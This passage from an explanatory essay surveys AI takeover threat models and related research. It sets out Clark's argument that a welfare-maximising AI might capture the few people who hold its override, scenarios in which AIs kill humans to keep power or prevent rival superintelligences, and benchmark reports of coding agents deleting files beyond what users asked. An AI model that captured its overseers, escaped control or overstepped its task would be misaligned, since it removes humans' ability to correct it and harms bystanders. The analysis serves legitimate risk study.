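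Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could fail in this way. If an AI were short of energy, it would do better to run its own robots than to feed workers, and it would have an incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." People would be much safer if the AI were short of computer chips instead. They don't need chips to survive, so the AI could give them energy in exchange for work and keep the chips for itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors to end an energy shortage. But it would also have a strong reason to end a chip shortage, and more chips would need more energy.

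Salib agreed with Filan's suggestion that comparative advantage is compatible with wages below subsistence. He said that no economy guarantees any particular wage, and that a huge oversupply of workers could push pay down to almost nothing.

Economists disagree about how likely this is. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider a case in which machines can replace workers but something else, such as land or energy, remains scarce. As the machines multiply, wages can fall relative to the price of the scarce resource, and its owners receive much of the gain. At worst, some people can no longer afford to live. They call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who feared that a growing population would outrun its food supply, although here the growing population is made up of machines rather than people.

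Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, a worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace her, and the share of total income paid as wages shrinks toward zero. This can happen without her wage falling, since she could earn as much as before while the economy grew a thousand times larger.

Restrepo's model and the Malthusian scenario both tie wages to what it would take for a machine to do the same work. They differ mainly over scarcity. Restrepo concentrates on labour and on computing power that keeps growing, so people can have a tiny share of the economy and still live decently. Korinek and Stiglitz worry more that machines and people will compete for the same limited resources. People with no savings depend on how much food, energy and housing a day's work will buy, and they may be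 able to buy less of all three even if their money wages rise.

### Whether people would be like ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks this is because people can't explain a job to an ant or agree on a price with it. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing people want, or nothing that people couldn't simply take. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong, because ants could do useful work in places too small for human hands, and people could pay them in sugar. Humans can talk to AIs, so an inability to communicate would not stop them from trading.

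Trade may not need language. In Bali, monkeys steal tourists' belongings and give them back in return for snacks. The monkeys are less intelligent and much weaker than the tourists, but they have learned which belongings people will trade food for.

A shared language might still not be enough for trade. Filan suggested to Salib that an AI's work could become so complicated that explaining a task to a person would take more effort than doing it. Even sweeping around a computer might require a particular brush and a list of parts not to touch. Salib agreed that the effort of explaining can prevent trade. Some of Grace's readers made the related point that ants lack the flexible thinking to carry out a deal, as well as the means to discuss one. People may be flexible enough for today's jobs but not for those a far more advanced AI would offer.

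Soares replies that an AI could replace people with better partners. Even if it would rather hire people than do without help, it might prefer machines it had designed for the job. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the example of selling a biscuit to Bernard Arnault for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the biscuit, he will buy it only if he can't get one more cheaply elsewhere.

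Soares's objection is compatible with Grace's point about communication. People can talk to AIs, which gives them a chance to trade that ants have never had. Soares questions how long that chance would last, since new machines could also talk to the AI and might need fewer resources to run. Human partners would be safest while the AI still couldn't build good replacements, or while building them would take more resources than it saved.

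### People with little to own or sell

Some people could do without AI customers. Salib and Goldstein expect people to go on hiring each other for many jobs, because an AI with more valuable things to do would charge too much. A village whose farmers owned their land could feed its carpenter and barber as it does now. But if an AI offered a landlord there ten times a tenant's rent to put solar panels on the land, the landlord could freely and legally accept, and the tenant would then lose both his home and his living.

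Governments could prevent much of this hardship by sharing out the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate the people who would otherwise lose. Compensation would help the tenant more than any right to trade, but he would need a government still willing to tax landowners and AI companies for his benefit, even if it no longer needed him as a worker or soldier.

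Many people already have no labor to sell. Small children and people too ill to leave their beds live on what relatives or the state provide. Giving AIs the right to make contracts would not leave these people with more to trade, and being able to talk to an AI would not earn them a living. They would be safe only if someone with property, wages or political power continued to support them.

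## Whether ordinary people would count as obstacles

People who own nothing and have no work to sell might still be safe from an AI if they posed no threat to it. That depends on whether only powerful people could get in its way.

### The few who hold the override

Clark argues that an AI that truly valued everyone's welfare might not leave alone the few people who can override it. He bases this on how few they are compared with the many people whose welfare depends on the AI.

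Such an AI would never kill everyone, because that would destroy what it valued. But the people who hold the override might still use it to block the AI's plans for reasons that have little to do with anyone's welfare, such as fear of a lawsuit, political pressure or rivalry with another company. If the AI could make sure they never used the override, it could expect to do more good by its own standards. Clark calls this capture. The override would still exist on paper, but the AI would have kept its holders from using it by interfering with what they knew or could do.

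Whether capture would advance an AI's goal depends partly on how many people it would harm. Suppose the goal is the total welfare of all 8.1 billion people, counted equally. Clark assumes that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators together employ about 20,000 people. Even if capture completely ruined all their lives, total welfare would fall by only about 2.5 parts in a million. If capture let the AI raise total welfare by one part in a thousand, the gain would be about 400 times the loss.

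In symbols, let ρ be the override-holders' share of the population and μ the share of their own welfare that capture destroys. Let N be the share of its goal that the AI expects to gain, after allowing for effort and the risk of getting caught. The AI's concern for welfare holds it back only if:

N ≤ μρ

Since μ can't be more than 1, the override-holders' share of the population must be at least as large as the share of its goal that the AI stands to gain. Clark doesn't estimate N, because nobody has measured the quantities that go into it. He shows how little an AI's concern for welfare might protect its overseers, but not how likely the AI is to act against them.

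An indifferent AI wouldn't care about harming its overseers, but it might have a practical reason to spare everyone else. People supply the electricity, hardware and repairs that keep it running, so while it needed their work, it could lose more than it gained by killing most of them. It would lose very little by neutralising a few thousand overseers. This supports the view that an AI would fight only the powerful, though Clark adds that AIs will need people less as they become more capable.

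Clark also compares AIs to employees and companies, which almost never try to remove their overseers by force. Instead they lobby, control what the overseers find out, and make themselves too useful to replace. An AI that gained power this way might kill nobody, and most people might not notice. But nobody could then correct the AI, even if it looked after them well.

### When concern for welfare would protect the overseers

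Clark's result fails if living under an unaccountable power is bad for people in itself, because capture then harms all 8.1 billion of them and it no longer matters that the overseers are few. It also fails for an AI that gives overriding weight to whoever is worst off, or that treats interfering with its overseers as something it must never do.

The size of the group that the AI serves also matters. If 200 residents oversee an AI that serves a town of 10,000, they are 2 per cent of the population, and the harm of ruining their lives would outweigh any gain of less than 2 per cent to the town's welfare. If the overseers live elsewhere and the AI cares only about the town, it gives the overseers' welfare no weight. Clark adds that an AI might escape its overseers' control without capturing anyone, and then its concern for their welfare would not stop it.

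An AI might also want to keep its overseers because they catch its mistakes. Clark discusses the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI is unsure what its goal should be. The AI treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would be a mistake, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. Clark limits his result to AIs that see no value in correction. He conjectures that most AIs will be like this, but accepts that it depends on how developers train them.

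People who can override an AI also respond to voters, customers and journalists, so the AI may be unable to influence them without misleading the public too. If the AI values everyone's welfare, this makes influencing them less attractive, because it would harm many more people. But an AI indifferent to people's welfare would have a reason to interfere even with those who have no power to override it.

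### A population that could build another superintelligence

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligent AI would have reason to fear humanity as a whole. People might be no threat to it themselves, but they would have just shown that they can build a superintelligence, and the next one they built might rival it. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to make everything it built strong enough to withstand whatever they created next.

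This argument also applies to people who like the AI or have never heard of it. A five-year-old is no danger now, but she could be one in twenty years if she becomes an engineer.

Still, few people could build a superintelligence. Today's most advanced AI systems require specialists, huge data centres and chips that only a handful of factories can make. An AI that controlled the factories and data centres would have removed most of the danger that someone would build a rival, without harming a farmer or a bus driver. This might not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, and people can pass on what they know. The AI would then have to watch people closely or destroy the industries needed to build a rival. Many bystanders depend on those industries for phones, hospitals and jobs.

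In the comments, Christiano replies that security would take up almost none of a very powerful AI's resources. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and still have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another commenter adds that the machines guarding people could also run people's homes and local services. Soares expects people to try to get round any monitoring, and asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

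They may both be right, but about different times. Soares's argument is strongest soon after a takeover, when the AI has beaten its opponents but has not yet built enough machines to watch eight billion people. It becomes much weaker once watching them takes almost no effort. An AI unwilling to wait might kill people who would soon have been no danger to it.

### The people who do the work

According to the essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an AI would have to defeat governments, armies and other large organisations, after which individuals would put up "almost no resistance". That is probably true of one person facing an AI alone. But ordinary people do most of the work in these organisations, and they can refuse to do it.

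In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and set up a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. The elected ministers fled. Workers across Germany went on strike, many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and he gave up within a week. Kapp could not govern without the strikers, even though hardly any of them had authority over the army.

An AI that depended on human labour would have the same problem. It might win over the head of a power company, but the engineers could still cut off its electricity, and lorry drivers could refuse to deliver its spare parts. Even an engineer who has never thought of resisting may later become an obstacle. The AI would have a reason to keep her alive, because it needs her work, but also a reason to threaten her.

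Ordinary workers would be much less of an obstacle if machines already did most of the work. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes what he considers the most likely route to catastrophe, in which AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, and would do the fighting in a war by the time anything goes wrong. A general strike would achieve very little in that world. Ordinary people would be less of a threat to the AI, but it would also no longer have a practical reason to keep them alive.

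### Not knowing who will resist

Even if very few people would resist, an AI might not know which ones. Suppose a country has 10 million people, and 1,000 of them would try to stop the AI. The AI predicts what each person would do and is right 99 per cent of the time. It correctly identifies 990 of the 1,000, but it also wrongly suspects 1 per cent of everyone else, which is almost 100,000 people. About 99 out of every 100 suspects would not have tried to stop it.

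If the AI only watches the suspects more closely, most will never notice. If it kills them all, about 100 harmless people die for every real opponent, so nearly all the victims of this targeted harm would be bystanders. A more accurate AI would make fewer of these mistakes. If it were wrong about only one person in a million, it would suspect about ten harmless people in the whole country.

The AI's own actions would also affect who resisted. People who would have put up with new rulers might fight them after seeing their neighbours die. Clark similarly argues that the override-holders would be most likely to use the override after a failed attempt to get rid of them.

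### Takeovers with few deaths and takeovers with many

In April 1974, a group of Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship in about a day, with only a handful of deaths. In July 1936, Spanish officers rose against an elected government but failed to take Madrid and Barcelona, where armed workers helped defeat them. The civil war that followed lasted almost three years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Both groups wanted to control the state, but the Spanish officers met far more resistance.

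In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, and his estimate of about 25 per cent is an average over these possibilities. Killing many people might improve an AI's chance of winning, or help it keep power if people could still threaten it slightly. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more AIs are out of control, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass death.

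Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AIs to kill more people while taking power than stronger ones would. A weak AI can't count on winning, so it has more to gain from anything that improves its chances. Christiano suggests it might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. Killing people might also be its only way to be sure they were harmless.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose each AI cares slightly about people and would lower its chance of success by up to one in a million to spare them.

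| AI | Chance of success if it spares people | Chance of success if it kills many | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 70% | Kills |
| Strong | 99% | 99.5% | Kills |
| Overwhelmingly strong | 99.99999999% | 100% | Spares |
| Weak, with human allies | 50% | 40% | Spares |

Killing people would improve the overwhelmingly strong AI's chances by only one in ten billion, so even slight concern for them is enough to stop it. The same amount of concern doesn't stop the AI in either of the first two rows. Greenblatt similarly thinks a tiny amount of concern could save people from an AI's industry but probably wouldn't save many from its struggle for power. He thinks saving them from that struggle would take much greater concern.

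In the last row, killing people makes the AI less likely to win. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while. Soldiers, officials or whole countries might help it, or at least stay neutral, if they expected to survive. They would have much less reason to do so if it had just killed many people like them. But the AI would need allies only until it could manage alone, and the people who had helped it win might then be no safer than anyone else.

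A weak AI therefore has more to gain from violence, but it also needs people more. It might kill enough of them to frighten the rest into working, while leaving enough alive to run the power stations. Human conquerors have often done the same. A stronger AI might kill far fewer people while taking power, but could more easily do without the survivors afterwards.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

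RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They excluded catastrophes that left survivors, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

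The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction through disease. They judged that deliberate heating could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which might disprove their hypothesis, but wrote that AI's part in this was unclear.

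The study concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says today's systems fall well short. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the report found these systems could not even cause humanity to lose control.

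Clark's AI might spare most people because it needs humans for maintenance. RAND likewise expected that, in the disease scenario, the infrastructure AI relies on would shut down once enough people had died. An AI whose robots could do all the maintenance would not have this reason to keep people alive.

RAND also found that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it. An AI could try to do so without hating people. If it killed everyone to prevent them from building a rival, as Soares fears, it would be trying to cause extinction, but only as a precaution. The study also recognised that a society might collapse and leave its survivors too few and too vulnerable to get through the next natural disaster. Humanity could then die out without anyone intending it.

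The finding about extinction is much less reassuring for any particular person. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so this would not count as extinction. But someone picked at random would have only a one in 10,000 chance of surviving. Mass death also doesn't require anyone to intend extinction, since a war can begin by mistake. Vermeer says a nuclear war started by AI would be "cataclysmic" even though some people would survive.

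Some people who warn about AI do mean extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. If RAND is right, most of that risk must come from AIs that set out to kill everyone, or from causes the study did not examine. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought a "bloody and horrible conflict" between AIs and humanity reasonably likely, but doubted that it would kill more than 99 per cent of people. The commenter later said that a death toll that high was unclear rather than unlikely.

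*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND's study on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three fields examined. Industrial expansion, a danger outside those fields, could kill everyone even if the AI saw nobody as an obstacle.

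## Harm as a side effect

Industry can ruin the place where people live without taking anything that belongs to them. Suppose an AI buys an empty stretch of desert, mines uranium there, and builds reactors and factories, paying for everything it uses. The wind could still carry heat and fumes from the factories to farmers who have never heard of the AI.

An AI could make the weather too hot for people's crops even if it left their land, power stations and water alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a separate danger, in which an AI deliberately takes resources.

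### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Engineers can reduce this waste heat but can't eliminate it, because converting energy into useful work always produces some. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how it would affect an Earth-like planet whose inhabitants kept using more energy. On Earth today, human waste heat averages only about 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

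We can make a rough calculation from their figures. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, which averages about 20 trillion watts over the 8,760 hours in a year. Sunlight supplies an average of 340 watts to each square metre of Earth, and about 30 per cent of it is reflected. The whole planet therefore absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts.

If energy use grew by a factor of 600, or a little over nine doublings, it would reach 12,000 trillion watts. That would add a tenth to the heat Earth absorbs. A planet loses heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. To get rid of a tenth more heat, Earth's temperature would therefore have to rise by a factor of:

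1.1^(1/4) ≈ 1.024

Earth's effective temperature, its temperature as seen from space, would rise from about 255 K to 261 K. The surface is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat. If the surface warmed in the same proportion, it would go from about 288 K to 295 K, a rise of 7°C.

The table gives the surface warming for different amounts of growth.

| Doublings of energy use | Power used (trillion watts) | Addition to absorbed heat | Surface warming |
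|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,300 | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 10,000 | 9% | 6°C |
| 10 | 20,000 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 82,000 | 68% | 40°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide. A rise of 12°C could cause enough heat stress to make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for most mammals, including people. With a rise of around 42°C, the planet could start losing its water.

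The industry's first six doublings have very little effect, and nearly all the damage to people comes from the next four. Someone monitoring the temperature might therefore see no reason to object until the industry was only a few doublings from ruining the climate.

At 2 per cent a year, roughly the growth rate since the industrial revolution, energy use would take more than 300 years to increase 600-fold. Balbi and Lingam find that even growth of 1 per cent a year would make a planet uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. If AI-run factories doubled their energy use every year, a 600-fold increase would take a little over nine years.

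### What the calculation leaves out

An AI could avoid much of this heat by moving its industry into space, which Balbi and Lingam consider one way for a civilisation to keep growing without overheating its planet. As Christiano argues, an AI might give up very little by taking this much care. But the first factories would have to be on Earth, and the damage would depend on how many times their number doubled before further growth moved to space.

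Solar power would also produce less warming than reactors, because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have heated the ground anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, even perfectly black panels add no more than about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collect. But if panels turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would have to cover about 35 per cent of Earth's surface to supply 12,000 trillion watts. Land makes up only 29 per cent, so covering it all with panels would still not be enough, and people would have nowhere to grow food.

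An AI might offset the waste heat by blocking some sunlight with mirrors in space. But the calculation assumes that the atmosphere and the amount of light Earth reflects stay the same, and Balbi and Lingam think the real warming would probably be greater.

Even an indifferent AI would have some reason to limit the heat, since computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But it would choose the limit to suit its machines, and a temperature that makes a data centre slightly more expensive to cool might already be too high for wheat.

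### Goals that leave something out

Machine learning researchers have studied a small-scale version of this problem for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot's objective covers only moving the box, the robot will knock the vase over if that gets the box there faster.

The designers didn't mention vases to the robot, which has the same effect as telling it that vases are worthless. Two plans that deliver the box equally well get the same score, whatever happens to the vase, so the robot will choose between them based on even the smallest saving of time.

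Leaving something out of an AI's goal can lead to extreme results. Suppose an AI runs a steelworks, its only goal is to make as much steel as possible, and the filters that remove soot from the chimneys use 1 per cent of its electricity. It will turn the filters off completely, because the electricity they use could make more steel. More generally, Russell has argued that a system that optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values if it gains anything by doing so.

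In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested two learning programs in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple environments like small board games. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it free to move. The programs got points for reaching the goal quickly and none for the state of the box. Both learned to push the box into the corner.

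These programs had no information about boxes or people, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A modern language model can explain why a broken vase would upset people. The important question now is whether that information affects what the model does when nobody has mentioned the vase.

### Penalties for impact

One proposed remedy is to subtract points for every change an AI makes to its surroundings, so that designers don't have to list everything people value. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds and breaks the vase, while the detour takes six and leaves it standing. Moving the box counts as one change and breaking the vase counts as another. The robot's score is:

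score = 10 − seconds − (penalty × number of changes)

If it stays still, it scores nothing.

| Penalty per change | Direct route | Detour | Staying still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The robot delivers the box without breaking the vase only when the penalty is between 2 and 4. With a lower penalty it still breaks the vase, and with a higher one it doesn't deliver the box at all.

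The designers also have to decide what counts as a change. If they compare the room with how it looked at the start, the robot loses points when somebody else moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop people from moving chairs. They could instead compare it with how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind found that this can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the robot earns points for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a change. Once the robot has its reward, it can avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

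Large projects make the choice of penalty harder. A new steelworks changes thousands of things, many of them on purpose, and a penalty strong enough to protect the climate might also stop the AI from building the steelworks. To protect bystanders, the penalty must count the changes that hurt them and become part of the AI's goals. An AI that had acquired goals its developers never intended might disregard the penalty.

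### Unrequested damage by AI agents

Today's AI agents, which can run commands and edit files on a person's computer, sometimes cause damage while carrying out a harmless request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example in which four agents were each asked to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project files, and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a working service. Three of the four deleted the passwords.

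Qu and colleagues ran four agent products about 7,500 times on 500 such tasks. On a set of paired tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that statement and changed nothing else, it overstepped 17.1 per cent of the time. As in the vase example, the problem arose from an omission, although the agent was better than the robot at respecting limits once somebody stated them.

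The software around a model also mattered. Models overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs in products that let them act freely, depending on the product and model, and in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs in one that stops to ask. So some of the damage is preventable without changing the model's goals, at least while someone is available to ask.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents finish a job but do damage along the way. In one task, a user wants to add the contents of one file to another, using a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent's script empties the first file after copying it. This prevents duplicates, but as a side effect the user loses the contents of a file they never asked anyone to change.

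On 150 tasks, four advanced agents did what the user asked 95.1 per cent of the time on average. In 58.2 per cent of all cases, they completed the task and also caused the damage the researchers were looking for. Checking only whether the task was done would have missed all of that damage.

These figures are weak evidence of how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues used AI models to reword ordinary tasks until an agent finished the task and did some damage, then kept the tasks that scored best for quality. Human reviewers judged 84 per cent of a sample of 25 to be valid tests. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that, in the worst result, agents changed unrelated files in 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks.

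*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found much less overreach in tests that started from real coding sessions. An AI judge rated from 1 to 10 how far three recent models went beyond what the user wanted. The models' average scores were between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score.

These tests suggest that serious damage is uncommon in everyday coding, but that a small change in how a request is worded can make it much more likely. They don't show that the agents are indifferent to people, because an agent that deletes the only copy of a password may have mistaken it for junk. The user loses the password either way. A very capable AI would make fewer such mistakes, so any damage it still did would be better evidence of what it cared about.

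### What people have done to other species

The best-known precedent for harm without malice is the human treatment of other animals. In 2019, IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, ranked the causes of nature's decline since 1970. On land and in fresh water, changes in land use, such as clearing forest for farms, did the most damage, followed by hunting, fishing, logging and other direct exploitation. At sea the order was reversed, mainly because of fishing.

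The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, a catalogue of species and the threats they face. In 2016, Sean Maxwell and colleagues counted the threats to more than 8,000 species on the list that were in danger or close to it. Direct exploitation threatened 72 per cent of them and farming threatened 62 per cent, with many species facing both. These counts don't measure how much damage each threat does, which may be why their order differs from the one IPBES gives for land.

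The farmer who clears a forest harms the animals in it incidentally, while the hunter harms an animal as a means, because he has a use for it. People have also sometimes killed animals as enemies. Tasmania's government paid bounties for thylacines, which farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. But such killing is not among the five main causes of species decline that IPBES lists. Being better at staying out of people's way would not make most declining species safer, because people keep moving into their habitats.

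The IUCN lists chimpanzees, the example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their close relatives, bonobos, as endangered. The threats it names include disease and hunting for meat as well as the loss of their forests. Some of the diseases come from people who wish the animals well. In Ivory Coast's Taï forest, chimpanzees have died of respiratory viruses that they probably caught from the researchers studying them, a side effect that nobody had foreseen.

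### Horses, and a valley in Africa

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, although nobody wished them harm. Cars, lorries and tractors did the animals' work more cheaply, so owners sent many to slaughter and bred fewer to replace them. Numbers later recovered somewhat because people enjoy riding.

What happened to horses is a precedent for people whose living depends on an employer who no longer needs them. The comparison is poor in one respect, because horses depended on their owners for food and for the chance to breed. People can feed themselves and have children without anyone's permission, as long as they still have land or an income.

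People have also done this kind of harm to each other. In the late 1950s, the government of the Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland dammed the Zambezi at Kariba to generate electricity for its mines and cities. The reservoir flooded the valley where the Gwembe Tonga farmed and forced about 57,000 of them to leave. The government was not at war with them and did not need their labour for the dam.

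Some of the Tonga refused to leave, and in September 1958 police opened fire at the village of Chisomo and killed eight of them. The Tonga had been bystanders until the plan required their valley, and those who refused to leave became obstacles. As the water rose, rangers and volunteers rescued thousands of stranded animals by boat. The people behind a large project can care about what it destroys, and work to save part of it, without giving up the project.

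### How far the comparison holds

People sometimes protect other species even when it is expensive. In 1978, the United States Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. The next year Congress exempted the dam from the law, and the Tennessee Valley Authority finished it. The fish survived, partly because biologists had moved some to other rivers. The case supports both sides, because the law protected a small fish that was no use to anyone, but the protection lasted only until enough powerful people wanted the dam.

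Developers train AI systems to be kind to people, whereas nobody trained the first farmers to care about wild oxen. If some of that training lasts, an AI might treat people better than people have treated animals. But training may also teach an AI how people behave when they are much stronger than their neighbours, and it is not clear which lesson would affect its behaviour more.

Humans often had no good alternative, either. A family that needed a field to survive the winter couldn't leave the forest standing and farm somewhere else. Hunters in the last ice age probably didn't know they were killing some of the last mammoths. A superintelligent AI would know what its factories were doing and could probably put them elsewhere. But people today know what happens when they clear a rainforest, and many still do it when they could afford not to. Better knowledge and more wealth have reduced some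 of the damage without ending it.

The comparison may also understate the risk from AI, which might not share people's need for clean water, stable weather and insects that pollinate crops.

### Which precedent to choose

Anyone who estimates the risk from history has to choose which precedents to use. Forecasters call a set of similar precedents a reference class. For example, an insurer uses one to estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects many reference classes for the arrival of an AI more capable than people.

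The table gives his estimates of the chance of human extinction in the 50 years after such an AI appears.

| Precedent | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

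The average based on other species is more than a thousand times the average based on known threats. Freitas-Groff gives most weight to species, because the usual arguments about AI concern intelligence and should apply to any intelligent newcomer. He thinks the figure for known threats is probably too low, since an asteroid does not pursue goals. He combined the classes in different ways and estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six.

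Even within a single class, the same evidence can give very different numbers, depending on how the arriving species is described. About half of all species of megafauna, meaning very large animals, died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the others have caused. If the precedent is the arrival of a great ape, the figure falls from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. If it is the arrival of any of about 450 primate species, the figure is 0.1 per cent.

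The estimate from inventions is just as sensitive. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the result depends mostly on how many past inventions count as threatening. Freitas-Groff's method amounts to dividing 0.5 by that number plus one. Seven threatening inventions would give about 6 per cent, and eighty would give about 0.6 per cent.

His data on islands test more directly whether a newcomer has to be a predator to be dangerous. Each species of predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eating mammals did not raise it. This is evidence against the idea that any powerful newcomer will destroy its neighbours by accident. But an AI's industry could change its surroundings much more than plant-eaters such as goats and rabbits do.

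Some critics reject the whole method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that existential risk from AI, unlike car accidents, has no reference class. Freitas-Groff agrees that such an AI would be unprecedented in a real sense and calls his work "a rough, non-academic exercise". He thinks the precedents are still a useful starting point, partly because they show what someone has to assume to reach a high or low estimate.

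The historical rate of catastrophes also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, 11 events since 1500 have each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's people within a decade, so the rate of such events is about 2 per cent a year. For events that killed 10 per cent, the rate is 0.2 per cent a year.

Freitas-Groff puts the share of resources that AI would control at between 5 and 60 per cent, much higher than his figures for extinction. He also cites an average decline of 69 per cent in monitored wildlife populations since 1970, although most of those species still exist. The average gives small and large populations equal weight, so it doesn't mean that 69 per cent of all wild animals have died.

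## Competition that harms people nobody means to harm

A single AI could avoid overheating Earth by building its factories a little more slowly, and lose almost nothing. An AI with rivals could lose a lot from the same delay, because the others would keep growing while it waited. AIs that would rather spare people might therefore ruin the places where people live to keep up with each other.

### A month's pause

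Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between AI systems. AIs at war might have to grow as fast as possible, or seize resources from people, to win. An AI that delayed its growth by a couple of days could let its rivals take a much larger share of resources, even though the same delay by all the AIs would barely reduce the total.

Suppose two blocs of AIs, each with its own factories and power plants, are the same size and double every month. One stops building for a month to keep Earth habitable, perhaps while it works out how to move its industry into space. Its rival doubles during that month and stays twice as large once both are growing at the same rate again, so the bloc that paused ends up with a third of the total instead of half.

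If a bloc pauses for as long as its rival takes to double d times, its share of the total is:

1 / (1 + 2^d)

| Length of pause | Share of the bloc that paused |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 3 days | 48.3% |
| 1 week | 46.0% |
| 1 month | 33.3% |
| 3 months | 11.1% |
| 1 year | 0.02% |

A patient AI with no rival would lose about one part in 120 billion by waiting a month. The bloc in the example loses a sixth of everything, which is 20 billion times as much.

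A pause by the first bloc might not save anyone, because the rival's factories would still heat the same air. Suppose people survive only if both blocs pause. The table shows the first bloc's share of the total in each case.

| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| **First bloc pauses** | 50%, people survive | 33%, people die |
| **First bloc keeps building** | 67%, people die | 50%, people die |

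A bloc that valued people's survival as much as a tenth of everything would value the top left outcome at 60, less than the 67 it could get by building while its rival paused. It would keep building whatever its rival did, even though it cared about people far more than slightly. A bloc that valued their survival as much as a fifth of everything would pause only if it were fairly sure that its rival would too.

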